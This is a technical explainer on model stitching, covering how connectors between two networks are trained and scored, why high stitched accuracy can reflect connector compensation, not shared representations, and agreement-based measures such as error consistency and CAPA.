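# How to judge a stitched neural network: success criteria beyond task accuracy

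## How a stitched network is built, trained and scored

Model stitching compares two trained neural networks. A researcher cuts both networks at some depth, joins the first part of one to the last part of the other through a small trained connector, and runs the result as a single network. If this hybrid still classifies images well, its accuracy is consistent with two explanations. Researchers usually infer compatibility, meaning that the two networks process their inputs in a similar way up to the cut, so one network's internal signals can stand in for the other's. The alternative is compensation, in which training may have shaped the connector to produce right answers from the later layers whether or not the two networks are alike inside.

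### Layers, activations and the cut

The networks discussed here are chains of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. The numbers a layer produces for a single input are its activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines a layer's representation as the table of its activations over a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Many authors also use the word for the function that turns inputs into activations.

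Two networks that start from different random weights end up with their neurons in a different order and on different scales, even after identical training. So plugging one straight into the other doesn't work. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tried it with image classifiers and got an error rate above 99%. It would fail even for two networks that differ in nothing except the order of their neurons, as Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out. Hence the connector. The stitched network is

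h(x) = g_late(T(f_early(x)))

where f is the front network, f_early is its layers up to the cut, g is the receiving network, g_late is its layers after the cut, and T is the connector. Both f and g are frozen, meaning that their weights stay fixed; training changes only T. The hybrid leaves out g_early, the first layers of g, but they matter for what follows, because g_early(x) is the activation that g_late would have received in the intact network. (Papers also call f the sender, source or bottom model, and g the receiver, target, end or top model.)

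The order of the two networks matters. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, illustrate this with the input and output of a single layer. A connector allowed to be as complex as the layer can easily map the input to the output by copying the layer, but no connector can recover the input if the layer has discarded information. They therefore stitch in both directions and take the lower of the two scores.

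### Why the connector is so simple

The connector is nearly always an affine map, T(a) = Wa + b, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. It can reorder, rescale and mix neurons, and drop those that g_late doesn't use, but it can't compute new nonlinear features.

In a convolutional network, the activations form a grid of positions with several channels at each position. The connector is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every position. In a transformer, which splits an image or text into pieces called tokens, the connector applies the same affine map to every token. Sharing the map keeps the connector small. For 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, a 1×1 convolution has 4,160 parameters, while an unrestricted affine map between two such layers would need more than four billion. If the two grids differ in size, a resizing step comes first. In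 *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used this approach to stitch every block of each of 16 small image classifiers into every block of the others.

Researchers restrict the connector because a powerful one could turn any representation into any other, which would make every pair of networks look alike. Bansal and colleagues summarize the principle as "Stitching is not learning". To check that their connectors were weak enough, they used an untrained network with random weights as the front network. The stitched network did badly when the cut was late, as it should, but rather well when the cut was early. Bansal and colleagues explain the early result by saying that early layers behave much like random ones, and another similarity measure gave the same result. Hernandez and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own random controls, but suggested that the connector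 can easily undo the effect of only a few random layers. If so, success at an early cut is weak evidence about the front network, however simple the connector.

The choice of connector also determines what "similar" means. If the connector can only reorder neurons, two representations count as similar only when their neurons match one to one. Many more pairs qualify if it can be any affine map. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched large vision models trained on different data for different purposes, and in their main comparisons they used a small two-layer nonlinear network as the connector. Such a connector can do more computation of its own than an affine map can, so they had to add a control for this (described below, under self-stitching).

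### Three ways to train it

Researchers train T towards one of three targets. Two of them use cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities q fit target probabilities p: CE(p, q) = −Σ p_c log q_c, summed over the classes c. When the target is a plain label, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the right class.

| Objective | Quantity to minimise, averaged over training inputs | Needs true labels? | Runs g_late during training? |
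|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | CE(y, h(x)), with y the true label | yes | yes |
| Output matching | CE(g(x), h(x)), with g(x) the receiving network's own probabilities | no | yes |
| Direct matching | ‖T(f_early(x)) − g_early(x)‖² | no | no |

Label matching trains the connector so that the stitched network gives correct answers, regardless of how it reaches them. Output matching trains it so that the stitched network reproduces the receiving network's answers, including wrong and low-confidence ones. Direct matching does not use the network's answers and trains the connector to produce activations close to those g would have produced at the cut.

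"Task loss matching" usually means label matching, as it does in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* by Balogh and Jelasity (2024). But in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) use the term for training on the receiving network's outputs. They also tried true labels and found the results so highly correlated that the choice made no difference to their main observations. However, in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) found that the two objectives can behave differently, and they treat them separately.

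Direct matching is the easy method to compute because it is ordinary linear regression. The front network's activations form a matrix A, with one row for each position in each image and an extra column of ones for the constant shift. The receiving network's activations at the same positions form a matrix B. The best connector is the matrix M that minimises ‖AM − B‖. The solution is M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of A, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix. This requires no iterative training. It also needs few images, because each one supplies a row per position. Balogh and Jelasity used 100 images, which would give 102,400 rows on a 32-by-32 grid.

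The other two objectives have no such formula, so researchers train T with gradient descent, passing the error back through the frozen layers of g. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from random starting values sometimes got stuck at a poor solution, while starting from the direct-matching solution worked consistently well. Later researchers have adopted the same starting point. Csiszárik and colleagues also correctly concluded that a stitching score is only a lower bound, since a low score may mean that the networks are incompatible or merely that nobody found the right connector.

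Mai and colleagues, for example, stitched DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, into SigLIP2, a model trained on images with text, after the second of 24 layers. When they trained the connector from a random start to match the labels, the hybrid reached 25.1% accuracy on a hard image-classification task. When they trained the same connector first to reproduce the receiving network's final features and then to match the labels, accuracy rose to 51.7%. The two networks and the cut were the same both times, so the first result alone would have wrongly suggested that the pair was incompatible.

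Direct matching penalises an error in a direction that g_late ignores as heavily as an equal error in a direction that its decision depends on. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore call direct matching potentially too penalising. They call the two output-based objectives potentially too forgiving.

### Choosing a score

The choice of what to train T on is separate from the choice of how to judge the finished network. Csiszárik and colleagues state that their framework evaluates a connector regardless of where it came from. In their own experiments, they trained T to imitate the receiving network's probabilities and then mostly reported accuracy on the true labels. One could also train on labels and then check how often h and g give the same answer. The most common pairing, training on labels and scoring by accuracy, is also the least demanding, because training pushes the connector towards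 what the score measures. Training and scoring then differ only in which images they use.

The standard score is relative accuracy, the accuracy of h divided by the accuracy of g. If g gets 94% of test images right and h gets 91%, relative accuracy is about 0.97. Bansal and colleagues prefer the difference in error, which they call the stitching penalty (three percentage points in this example). With ten equally common classes, random guessing would give a relative accuracy of about 0.11 against a 94% network, and a stitching penalty of 84 percentage points.

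Relative accuracy can also exceed 1. Bansal and colleagues stitched a front network trained on 25,000 images into a receiving network trained on 10,000, and the hybrid was more accurate than the receiving network. They counted this in favour of stitching, as a sign that better representations of the same kind can be inserted into weaker networks. They may be right, but any score above 1 also proves that the hybrid makes some predictions that g does not, because a hybrid that reproduced every prediction of g would score exactly 1.

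Almudévar and Ortega interpret the score in information-theoretic terms. The gap is the cross-entropy of the best stitched network on the true labels minus that of g, or zero if the difference is negative. They prove that this gap equals the information about the label that g's representation offers beyond f's, counting only what g_late can extract with the permitted connectors. A gap of zero is a precise but narrow sense of compatibility, because the two representations may still carry different information about anything in the image other than the label.

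To compare two networks at every depth, researchers draw a stitching plot. The horizontal axis shows how many layers come from the front network, f, and the vertical axis shows the score. The left end is the receiving network, g, on its own, and the right end is f on its own. Every point in between is a separate hybrid with its own connector. A level curve between the two ends means that the networks can be joined at any depth with little loss in score, and a dip shows a depth at which the join fails. The end points involve no stitching, so they don't measure compatibility, but they are useful as reference values. If the vertical axis shows how often each network agrees with g, the left end is 1 by definition and the right end shows how often f and g agree. The plot assumes that layers pair off by depth. For joins between arbitrary layers, Hernandez and colleagues used a grid instead, with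 f's layers along one side and g's along the other.

Self-stitching means stitching a network to itself. If both sides are cut at the same layer, the ideal connector is the identity, which makes the hybrid identical to the original network. Because this answer is known in advance, same-layer self-stitching is a good test of the method. If the two sides are cut at different layers, the hybrid either skips some of the network's layers or runs some of them twice.

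Mai and colleagues used self-stitching as a control. They trained their connector on data that the original models had not been fitted to, so a gain in accuracy could come from the connector adapting to the new task. To test this, they inserted the same connector into each model on its own and trained it in the same way. The hybrids beat these controls at every depth they tested, so the capacity of the connector alone does not explain the gain.

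### What the early papers took success to show

Stitching began with Lenc and Vedaldi, who called their hybrids "Franken-CNNs" (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). They wanted to know whether two networks capture the same visual information, and they called two representations equivalent if a simple map could turn the first network's activations into approximately the second's. Their receiving network was AlexNet, an image classifier. Cutting after the first convolutional layer left its error at 43%, whichever front network they used. Cutting after the fifth raised it to 50% with a front network trained on the same images and to 65% with one trained to recognise places. They concluded that early layers are generic and interchangeable, and that later ones are more specific to their task.

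They define equivalence in terms of activations but trained E on the labels. A companion experiment in the same paper showed that training on labels and training on activations can give different results. In it, they looked for a map that would undo the effect of turning an image upside down. From the third layer onwards, the map trained on labels classified better than the map trained on activations but reproduced the activations less accurately.

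Two groups independently revived the method in 2021. Bansal and colleagues contrasted a "snowflakes" world, in which every successful network is different inside, with an "Anna Karenina" world, in which all successful networks are alike. They found that networks trained from different random starts could be stitched at every layer with at most about 3 points of extra error. They named this property stitching connectivity and took it to mean that such networks have "essentially equivalent internal representations". Csiszárik and colleagues asked only whether one network can achieve its task using another's representations. They called pairs where this worked "matchable" and treated them as known cases of functional similarity for testing other measures.

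What stitching measures is still usually called "functional similarity", but the usual score doesn't fully test for that as it is defined. Klabunde and colleagues define functional similarity as similarity of output behaviour, then report that researchers most commonly compare stitched networks by a quality measure such as accuracy, though other measures would work. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing where to stitch, describes functional similarity as whether the hybrid preserves the receiving network's original output behaviour, "typically measured via task accuracy". Two networks can have the same accuracy and still produce quite different outputs. If h and g are each right on 90% of inputs, they may make exactly the same mistakes, or they may make entirely separate ones and disagree on a fifth of all inputs, and relative accuracy is 1 in both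 cases.

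## What a working stitched network can and cannot show

When a stitched network classifies well, researchers usually call the two networks compatible. They may mean that the labels can be recovered from the front network's activations, that the receiving network still behaves as it did before stitching, or that both networks rely on the same patterns in the image. High accuracy shows only that the labels can be recovered.

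### Label recovery, preserved behaviour and shared cues

Label recovery is the weakest claim. It requires that some permitted connector T makes h(x) = y for most new inputs x, where y is the true label. The later layers of g are fixed and turn activations into labels, but they need not do so the way they did before stitching.

The hybrid preserves the receiving network's behaviour only if its output h(x) is close to that network's output g(x) on each input, including inputs the receiving network gets wrong. Csiszárik and colleagues therefore distinguished a connector that imitates the receiving network from one that solves the task.

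Two networks share cues if they rely on the same input patterns, such as the shape of an object or the colour behind it. Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that a meaningful notion of functional similarity should reflect whether networks share cues, as do Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. Smith and colleagues give the example of two networks that identify birds from photographs, one by shape and the other by plumage. They count the networks as different even if both are always right, because a rule that works on one set of photographs may fail on another.

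Preserved behaviour on a dataset doesn't guarantee that two networks use the same cues. Suppose every seven in a dataset has a green background and no other digit does. A network that relies on shape and a network that relies on colour will both answer "seven" on the same pictures. Only a picture that breaks the pairing, such as a seven on a red background or a three on a green one, would tell them apart. Networks that use the same cues can also behave differently, since two networks can both rely on shape and still confuse different digits.

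Compensation is success that comes from what the connector learned, not from a match between the two representations. What counts as compensation therefore depends on which match is at issue:

- If the claim is label recovery, compensation means that the connector computes features of its own and the front layers get the credit. Keeping the connector affine largely rules this out.
- If the claim is preserved behaviour, compensation means that the connector gets right labels by changing the receiving network's answers, for instance by correcting its mistakes.
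- If the claim is shared cues, compensation means that the connector converts a signal about one pattern into activations that g_late normally receives for another. A green background then has the same effect on g_late as the shape of a seven.

### The usual argument and its missing step

The reasoning from accuracy to similarity goes roughly like this:

1. The stitched network is accurate on images that the connector was not trained on.
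2. An affine connector is too weak to solve the task by itself.
3. So the front layers supply what the receiving layers need, and the two representations carry the same information.

Bansal and colleagues rely on something close to this when they say that two networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations would fail to stitch. Hernandez and colleagues put the intuition more cautiously, saying that if two representations can serve similar purposes, then "in some sense they encode similar information".

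The first premise is a measurement, and the second is reasonable for most cuts, but the conclusion is stronger than they support. The class information must come from the front layers, because a fixed map can't create information about an image. But g_late assigns the right class to a great many activations besides the one g_early would have produced, so the front layers have to supply only the image's class.

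Hernandez and colleagues ran into this problem in their grid of stitches between small image classifiers. They expected each front layer to join well to one or two receiving layers at a similar depth. Instead, each joined well to every receiving layer at the same proportional depth or earlier, so activations from near the end of one network could enter another near its start. They suggested that networks might keep more detail about the image than people assume, or that the connector might produce activations that happen to give the right labels but are quite unlike those the receiving layers normally get. They called the second explanation the "hacking" hypothesis and tried to confirm it by comparing activations, but the results were inconclusive.

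### How one affine map can relocate ten clusters

Simple linear algebra shows why this kind of hacking can be easy. Suppose there are ten classes and the cut leaves one activation vector per image. For each class k, let μₖ be the front network's mean activation and let vₖ be any activation that g_late assigns to that class. The aim is to find a single affine map that sends every μₖ to its vₖ.

Such a map exists whenever the ten means are affinely independent, which means that the nine differences μₖ − μ₁₀ are linearly independent. Ten points drawn at random from a continuous distribution in nine or more dimensions almost always satisfy this, and the layers in question have dozens to thousands of dimensions. Put the nine differences in the columns of a matrix D, and put the differences vₖ − v₁₀ in the columns of a matrix V. Then take

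W = VD⁺ and b = v₁₀ − Wμ₁₀

where D⁺ is again the pseudoinverse. Because the columns of D are independent, D⁺D is the identity. So W(μₖ − μ₁₀) = vₖ − v₁₀, and therefore Wμₖ + b = vₖ for all ten classes.

Real activations scatter around their class mean. An activation μₖ + e lands at vₖ + We, and the label is correct as long as We is too small to carry it across one of g_late's class boundaries. W removes every part of e that lies outside the nine-dimensional space spanned by the differences. In a layer with 512 dimensions and equal scatter in all directions, that removes about 98% of the variance. Well-separated clusters are therefore enough for correct labels, unless the means are close to affinely dependent, in which case D⁺ is large and amplifies what remains of e.

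The derivation holds regardless of why the front network's activations form clusters, which could reflect shape, colour or birdsong. It also holds for any pairing of clusters with targets. Ten clusters can be paired with ten labels in 3,628,800 ways, and a map of the same form exists for each.

At the last possible cut, just before the final classification layer, g_late is a single affine layer followed by a fixed conversion to probabilities. The connector and g_late together therefore form one affine map from the front activations to the class scores. If the rows of g_late's weight matrix are linearly independent, a suitable connector can make this map any linear classifier, so the best achievable accuracy depends only on the front network. Stitching at this cut is then equivalent to fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, and gives no information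 about the receiving network.

The connector is more constrained at earlier cuts in a convolutional network, because the activations form a grid and it applies the same W and b at every position. Take 64 channels on a 7-by-7 grid. To send ten class means to ten arbitrary grids, the connector would have to send 490 vectors to 490 targets, but at most 65 points in a 64-dimensional space can be affinely independent. The connector also can't move a signal from one position to another, so it can't produce the outline of a seven from activations that are uniform across the grid. The cluster argument is therefore only suggestive at these cuts. The later layers might still work with some grid that the connector can produce, even an unnatural one, but this has to be tested experimentally.

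### Colour networks stitched into shape networks

Smith and colleagues ran that experiment with networks whose cues they controlled. They gave each digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its own background colour, which varied slightly from image to image. Either the shape of the digit or the background colour is therefore enough to classify an image.

Smith and colleagues trained separate ResNet-18s, a common small image classifier, on altered versions of this data. They trained the shape network to classify digits on randomly chosen backgrounds, so colour did not predict the label. They trained the colour network to classify the backgrounds in the same kind of image, and a colour-only network on plain patches of colour with no digit. They then used label matching to train a 1×1 convolutional connector, with a normalisation step on either side, on the original data, where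 shape and colour both predict the label.

The shape network alone classified 97.8% of the test images correctly, and the colour-only network classified 99.9%. A hybrid with the colour network in front, cut before the first block of layers, also reached 99.9%. Hybrids in this order beat the shape network alone at all five cuts. By the usual standard these networks are fully compatible, although one classifies by colour and the other by shape.

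Restricting the connector more tightly does not necessarily expose the mismatch. Smith and colleagues tried this on a similar pair by penalising large connector weights. A mild penalty left accuracy at 99.9% or above at every cut. A penalty ten times stronger lowered accuracy at some cuts, but it also lowered accuracy in the control, in which they stitched the colour network into itself. At four of the six cuts, the mismatched pair was more accurate than the control, so the stronger penalty made the test harder but no better at telling matched networks from mismatched ones.

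When the shape network was stitched into itself, an identity connector would have kept its accuracy at 97.8%, but the trained connector raised it to 99.5%. Smith and colleagues conclude that the connector does more than align representations. The extra accuracy probably came from the background colour. With VGG19, an older architecture, a shape network stitched to itself improved when colour predicted the digit in the connector's training data, but scored about the same as before when the backgrounds were random.

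### Removing the digit, and then the network

A colour network may still let some information about shape through its early layers, even if its own answers don't depend on it. The connector could then have used that information, and the match would be partly genuine. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a receiving network trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST and stitched the colour-only network into it, training and testing the connector on plain colour patches, which contain no digits. The receiving network scores 99.0% on greyscale MNIST, and the hybrid scored 100% on the colours at every cut.

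Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from normal practice, because the hybrid is now doing a task that the receiving network never learned. The 100% and the 99.0% are scores on different data. Still, the result rules out leaked shape as an explanation and shows that the later layers of a digit classifier can sort colours perfectly if a connector supplies suitable activations. In a single test, an untrained front network also gave 100% at every cut. Plain colours are so easy to separate that random layers keep them apart, so Bansal and colleagues' check, which uses an untrained network, would not reveal the problem here.

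Smith and colleagues then removed the front network. For each class, they drew one random array of numbers with the same dimensions as the activations the connector normally receives, then added noise to it to make thousands of examples. These clusters don't come from images, so the only thing to recognise in them is which cluster a point belongs to. The connector fitted them to the shape network with no loss of accuracy.

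It also worked on a much larger scale. The receiving network was now a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and there were 1,000 noise clusters to match. The bottom row of this table gives the results, and the other rows show three other pairings from the same experiments. All figures are percentages of inputs for which the top prediction was right. The last column is the unstitched receiving network's accuracy, which Smith and colleagues used as the bar for success.

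| Front → receiving | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.40 | 19.00 | 25.00 | 46.20 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |

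The noise fails at the first two cuts and succeeds from the third, roughly as we would expect from the cluster argument. Early in the network the grid is large, the channels are few, and many layers remain that might not process an unnatural activation properly. But the early failures could also be due to the connectors' training. Smith and colleagues trained each connector for only 20 passes through the data without tuning the settings, and they suspect that longer training might have made some of the earlier cuts work.

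To test whether separation between clusters matters, Smith and colleagues widened the noise around each cluster centre. At one cut into an MNIST network, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% as they doubled the radius from 0.5 to 1.0. The drop is small but consistent with their explanation. The explanation fits VGG19 less well, because noise stitched well into some VGG19 networks and poorly into others. For the worst of these, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the connector's random starting values. They point out that VGG19's grid at that cut has about 21 times as many positions as the corresponding ResNet-18 grid, and that a 1×1 connector may not easily produce the necessary spatial patterns.

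### The same network with its labels shifted

In another experiment, the front and receiving networks were the same network. Smith and colleagues cut a trained MNIST classifier, rejoined it with a connector, and trained the connector on labels shifted up by one, so that the right answer was "1" for a picture of a 0 and "0" for a picture of a 9. The activations for a 0 and a 1 must differ, or the network could not tell the two digits apart. Yet at later cuts the hybrid was as accurate on the shifted labels as the original network was on the original ones, and at early cuts it lost only some accuracy. Accuracy followed a similar curve across cuts for every other shift they tried. They also repeated the experiment on colour-only images, where accuracy was sometimes perfect even with the cut before the first block.

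Here the front and receiving networks are the same network, so they share every cue, and the identity would have been a perfect connector for the original labels. The connector still has to compensate to match the shifted labels. Compensation can therefore occur between fully compatible networks, so a test for it has to examine the particular connector as well as the pair of networks. The case also shows that a hybrid can recover labels without preserving the original network's behaviour. If the hybrid is right on 99% of the shifted labels and the original network is right on 99% of the true ones, they can give the same answer on at most 2% of images.

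### Photographs, birdsong and failed stitches

The other rows of the table involve networks trained on real data, where nobody knows exactly which cues a network uses. Smith and colleagues offer these rows as supporting evidence and base their claims on the controlled experiments.

Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer predicts an image's class, so a network has to rely on shape. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet tend to rely on texture. When the texture-leaning network supplied the early layers and the shape-leaning one supplied the rest, the hybrid met the success criterion at cuts from the third block onwards. With the networks swapped, it failed at every cut.

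That failure doesn't show that shape-based activations are useless to a texture-based network. The 76.13% bar is the ImageNet network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the hybrid had to classify stylised ones, on which even the Stylized network scores only 56.18%. The hybrid's 49.17% at the final layer looks respectable next to that figure. Smith and colleagues also report a weaker bar, the unstitched ImageNet network's 7.15% accuracy on stylised pictures. The hybrid beats that at every cut, so whether this stitch failed depends on which bar is used.

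The birdsong result also needs careful interpretation. The receiving network identifies ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and the front network is an ImageNet classifier limited to ten classes of photograph. The paper's text describes the pair the other way round, but the results and the 77.98% bar fit this direction. The hybrid passes the bar only at the final layer, where stitching amounts to a linear probe, so its 88.40% accuracy there mostly shows that an ImageNet network can separate ten kinds of photograph, which was already known. The 75.60% accuracy one cut earlier is better evidence that the later layers of a birdsong classifier can handle activations from photographs, since the birdsong classifier scores only 6.59% on the same photographs without a connector.

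Smith and colleagues found a similar effect outside classification, with autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from that code. When they joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits, the hybrid turned shirts and bags into recognisable digits. They judged these results by eye.

Smith and colleagues consider one explanation that would support the usual argument. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, well-trained models converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, which would explain why they stitch. They reject this explanation for their cases because it is hard to say what reality photographs, birdsong and random noise have in common, whereas clustering explains the stitching in all of them. The objection is sound, but it does not show that the hypothesis is false elsewhere. Similarly, these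 experiments show that the networks Bansal and colleagues stitched together might well have stitched even if they were different inside, but they don't show whether those networks were in fact different.

A failed stitch is also inconclusive. Smith and colleagues point out that a suitable affine map may not exist, or that training may not have found it. Mai and colleagues, for example, doubled a hybrid's accuracy by training its connector differently. The stitch may also fail because the front network is too inaccurate on the task to separate the classes well, which has little to do with the receiving network.

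### The case for measuring label recovery

Label recovery is still a reasonable thing to measure. Almudévar and Ortega define functional similarity relative to a chosen task, and Bansal and colleagues count it as an advantage that stitching ignores whatever the task doesn't need. They imagine appending 1,000 random numbers to every activation vector. This would lower a geometric measure of similarity without meaningfully changing the representation, whereas a connector can discard the extra numbers. They accept that the result therefore depends on the task.

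For an engineer, label recovery may be all that matters. It even helps if the connector compensates for a mismatch between the models. Mai and colleagues use stitching to save computation in AI systems that process each image with two large vision models. Their method lets the models share early layers and keeps only some of the later layers separate. In one such system, adding a full second model would require 100% more resources. A design that shared 22 layers delivered 45% of the second model's benefit for 4.3% more resources, and one that shared 14 layers delivered 84% for 40% more.

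Smith and colleagues found a contradiction in Bansal and colleagues' view that a score above the receiving network's own is a sign of better front layers. Putting the colour-only network in front of the shape network raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and putting the shape network in front of the colour-only network raised it from 68.6% to 98.5%, so each network's front layers would have to be better than the other's. Both gains are real, but each hybrid had a connector trained on the test task and the unstitched networks did not, so the comparison does not separate the effect of that training from the quality of the front layers. A label recovery result still holds for one front network, one connector family and one task, but a score above the receiving network's own does not show which network has the better front layers.

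### Four test cases

Claims about preserved behaviour and shared cues need criteria other than accuracy, and those criteria should be tested on examples where the answer is known in advance. Four of the experiments above provide such examples. In each, a stitched network can reach high accuracy, and we know from the experiment's design what the connector must be doing.

| Test case | Front → receiving | Connector's data | Preserved behaviour? | Shared cues? |
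|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour into shape | colour network → shape network | digits whose background colour also predicts the label | nearly, on this data | no |
| Colour-only | colour-only network → greyscale MNIST network | plain colour patches | no: the receiving network never learned to name colours | no |
| Clustered noise | random clusters → MNIST or ImageNet network | the clusters themselves | undefined, as there is no image to give the receiving network | undefined |
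| Shifted labels | a network → itself | its own training images, labels moved by one | no: almost every answer changes | yes |

The colour-into-shape case is the hardest of the four to detect. The hybrid and the shape network are both right on nearly all the test images, so they agree on nearly all of them, and comparing only their answers on those images will reveal little wrong. A useful criterion must also give a good score to same-layer self-stitching with an identity connector, since this leaves the network unchanged.

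## Agreement with the receiving network's predictions and errors

Most researchers, including Balogh and Jelasity, score a hybrid by its relative accuracy. This score can't show whether the hybrid preserves the receiving network's behaviour, because equally accurate networks may fail on different inputs. *Rashomon Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about learning algorithms in general. The next step is to compare the hybrid's answers with the receiving network's on each test image.

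### How far accuracy limits agreement

Agreement is the share of inputs on which two networks predict the same class. Computing it requires no true labels, but the networks' accuracies limit its possible values.

Let a be the accuracy of the receiving network g and b the accuracy of the stitched network h, on the same images. Let m be the share of images that both networks miss, and s the share on which they give the same wrong answer, so s is at most m. Adding the two error rates counts the shared misses twice, so at least one network misses (1 − a) + (1 − b) − m of the images. Both networks get the remaining a + b − 1 + m right. They also agree on the share s, which gives

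agreement = a + b − 1 + m + s

Agreement is lowest when the networks never miss the same image. Then m and s are zero, and agreement is a + b − 1. If the accuracies add up to less than 1, the lower limit is zero. Agreement is highest when the less accurate network misses every image that the more accurate one misses and gives the same wrong answer each time. Then m and s both equal the smaller error rate, and agreement is 1 − |a − b|.

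Suppose the receiving network gets 92% of images right and the hybrid gets 91%. Relative accuracy is high, at 0.99, but on 10,000 test images the hybrid could have changed between 100 and 1,700 of the receiving network's answers, so agreement could be anywhere from 83% to 99%.

The range of possible agreement narrows as accuracy rises. Two networks that are both right on 99.5% of images must agree on at least 99% of them, so high agreement on an easy dataset like MNIST adds almost nothing to what the accuracies already show. The upper limit on agreement is useful when the hybrid is more accurate than the receiving network. If the receiving network g scores 80% and the hybrid h scores 88%, they disagree on at least 8% of images, however well their representations appear to match by other measures.

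### Errors on the same inputs

Accurate networks agree mostly on images that both get right, and these reveal little about how either network works. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore focuses on errors. It examines whether image classifiers and people recognise objects in the same way, arguing that two systems with the same strategy should find the same individual images hard.

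Their measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer is right or wrong. The observed overlap c_obs is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, which in the notation above is a + b − 1 + 2m. The overlap to expect from two unrelated networks with the same accuracies is

c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

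This is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for how far two raters agree beyond chance, applied here to whether each answer is right or wrong. Zero means as much overlap as chance would give, and a negative value means less.

If the receiving network is 92% accurate and the hybrid is 91% accurate, c_exp is 0.844. If both misclassify the same 6% of the images, c_obs is 0.95 and κ is about 0.68. If they share only 1%, c_obs is 0.85 and κ is about 0.04. Relative accuracy is 0.99 in both cases. Unrelated networks with these accuracies would both misclassify about 0.7% of the images by chance, so a shared 1% is barely above chance. Because the networks make different numbers of errors, κ can't reach 1 here. Its maximum is 0.94, when the hybrid misclassifies every image that the receiving network does.

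Accurate networks make few errors, so κ can be noisy. For these accuracies, two unrelated networks would usually score within 0.02 of zero on 10,000 images, but only within about 0.16 on 160 images, the number Geirhos and colleagues used in some of their experiments. They simulate unrelated observers to find the range of κ expected by chance, because the confidence interval Cohen originally proposed is wrong. They also advise testing where accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance, which is one reason they used line drawings, silhouettes and other unusual pictures.

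In their results, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and wiring, had a κ of 0.793 on line drawings. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.711. Pairs of people averaged 0.331 on those pictures, and ResNet-50 paired with a person averaged 0.068. Nobody had stitched any of these networks together, so a κ of 0.7 between a hybrid and its receiving network might be no higher than the κ between two ordinary classifiers.

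Two networks can have a κ above zero without using similar strategies, because some test images are blurred, ambiguous or mislabelled and almost any classifier will miss them. Geirhos and colleagues interpret a κ above zero as a sign of similar strategies, but they also say that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, sorting algorithms that work differently and always return the same list.

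### Which wrong answer

Error consistency (κ) treats all wrong answers as equal. If the receiving network classifies a cat as a dog and the hybrid classifies it as a lorry, κ counts this as agreement. Two networks that misclassify exactly the same images have a κ of 1 even if they never give the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fixed this with a measure they call CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. They built it to compare language models that grade or train one another, and they also give a version for classification. The full measure uses the networks' output probabilities. If only the predicted classes are available, each prediction counts as having probability 1, and the observed term becomes plain agreement. With C classes, the formula is then

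CAPA = (agreement − c) / (1 − c), where c = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (C − 1)

The division by C − 1 reflects an assumption that unrelated networks spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong classes. With two classes, only one wrong answer is possible, so the formula reduces to error consistency.

The table applies both measures to the 92% and 91% networks on a ten-class task. The low end of each range is for networks that never give the same wrong answer, and the high end is for networks that always do when both are wrong.

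| Images both networks miss | Agreement | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84–85% | 0.04 | 0.01–0.07 |
| 3% | 86–89% | 0.29 | 0.14–0.32 |
| 6% | 89–95% | 0.68 | 0.32–0.69 |
| 8% | 91–99% | 0.94 | 0.44–0.94 |

A κ of 0.68 can therefore occur with a CAPA of only 0.32. This would mean the hybrid tends to misclassify the same images as the receiving network but makes different predictions for them.

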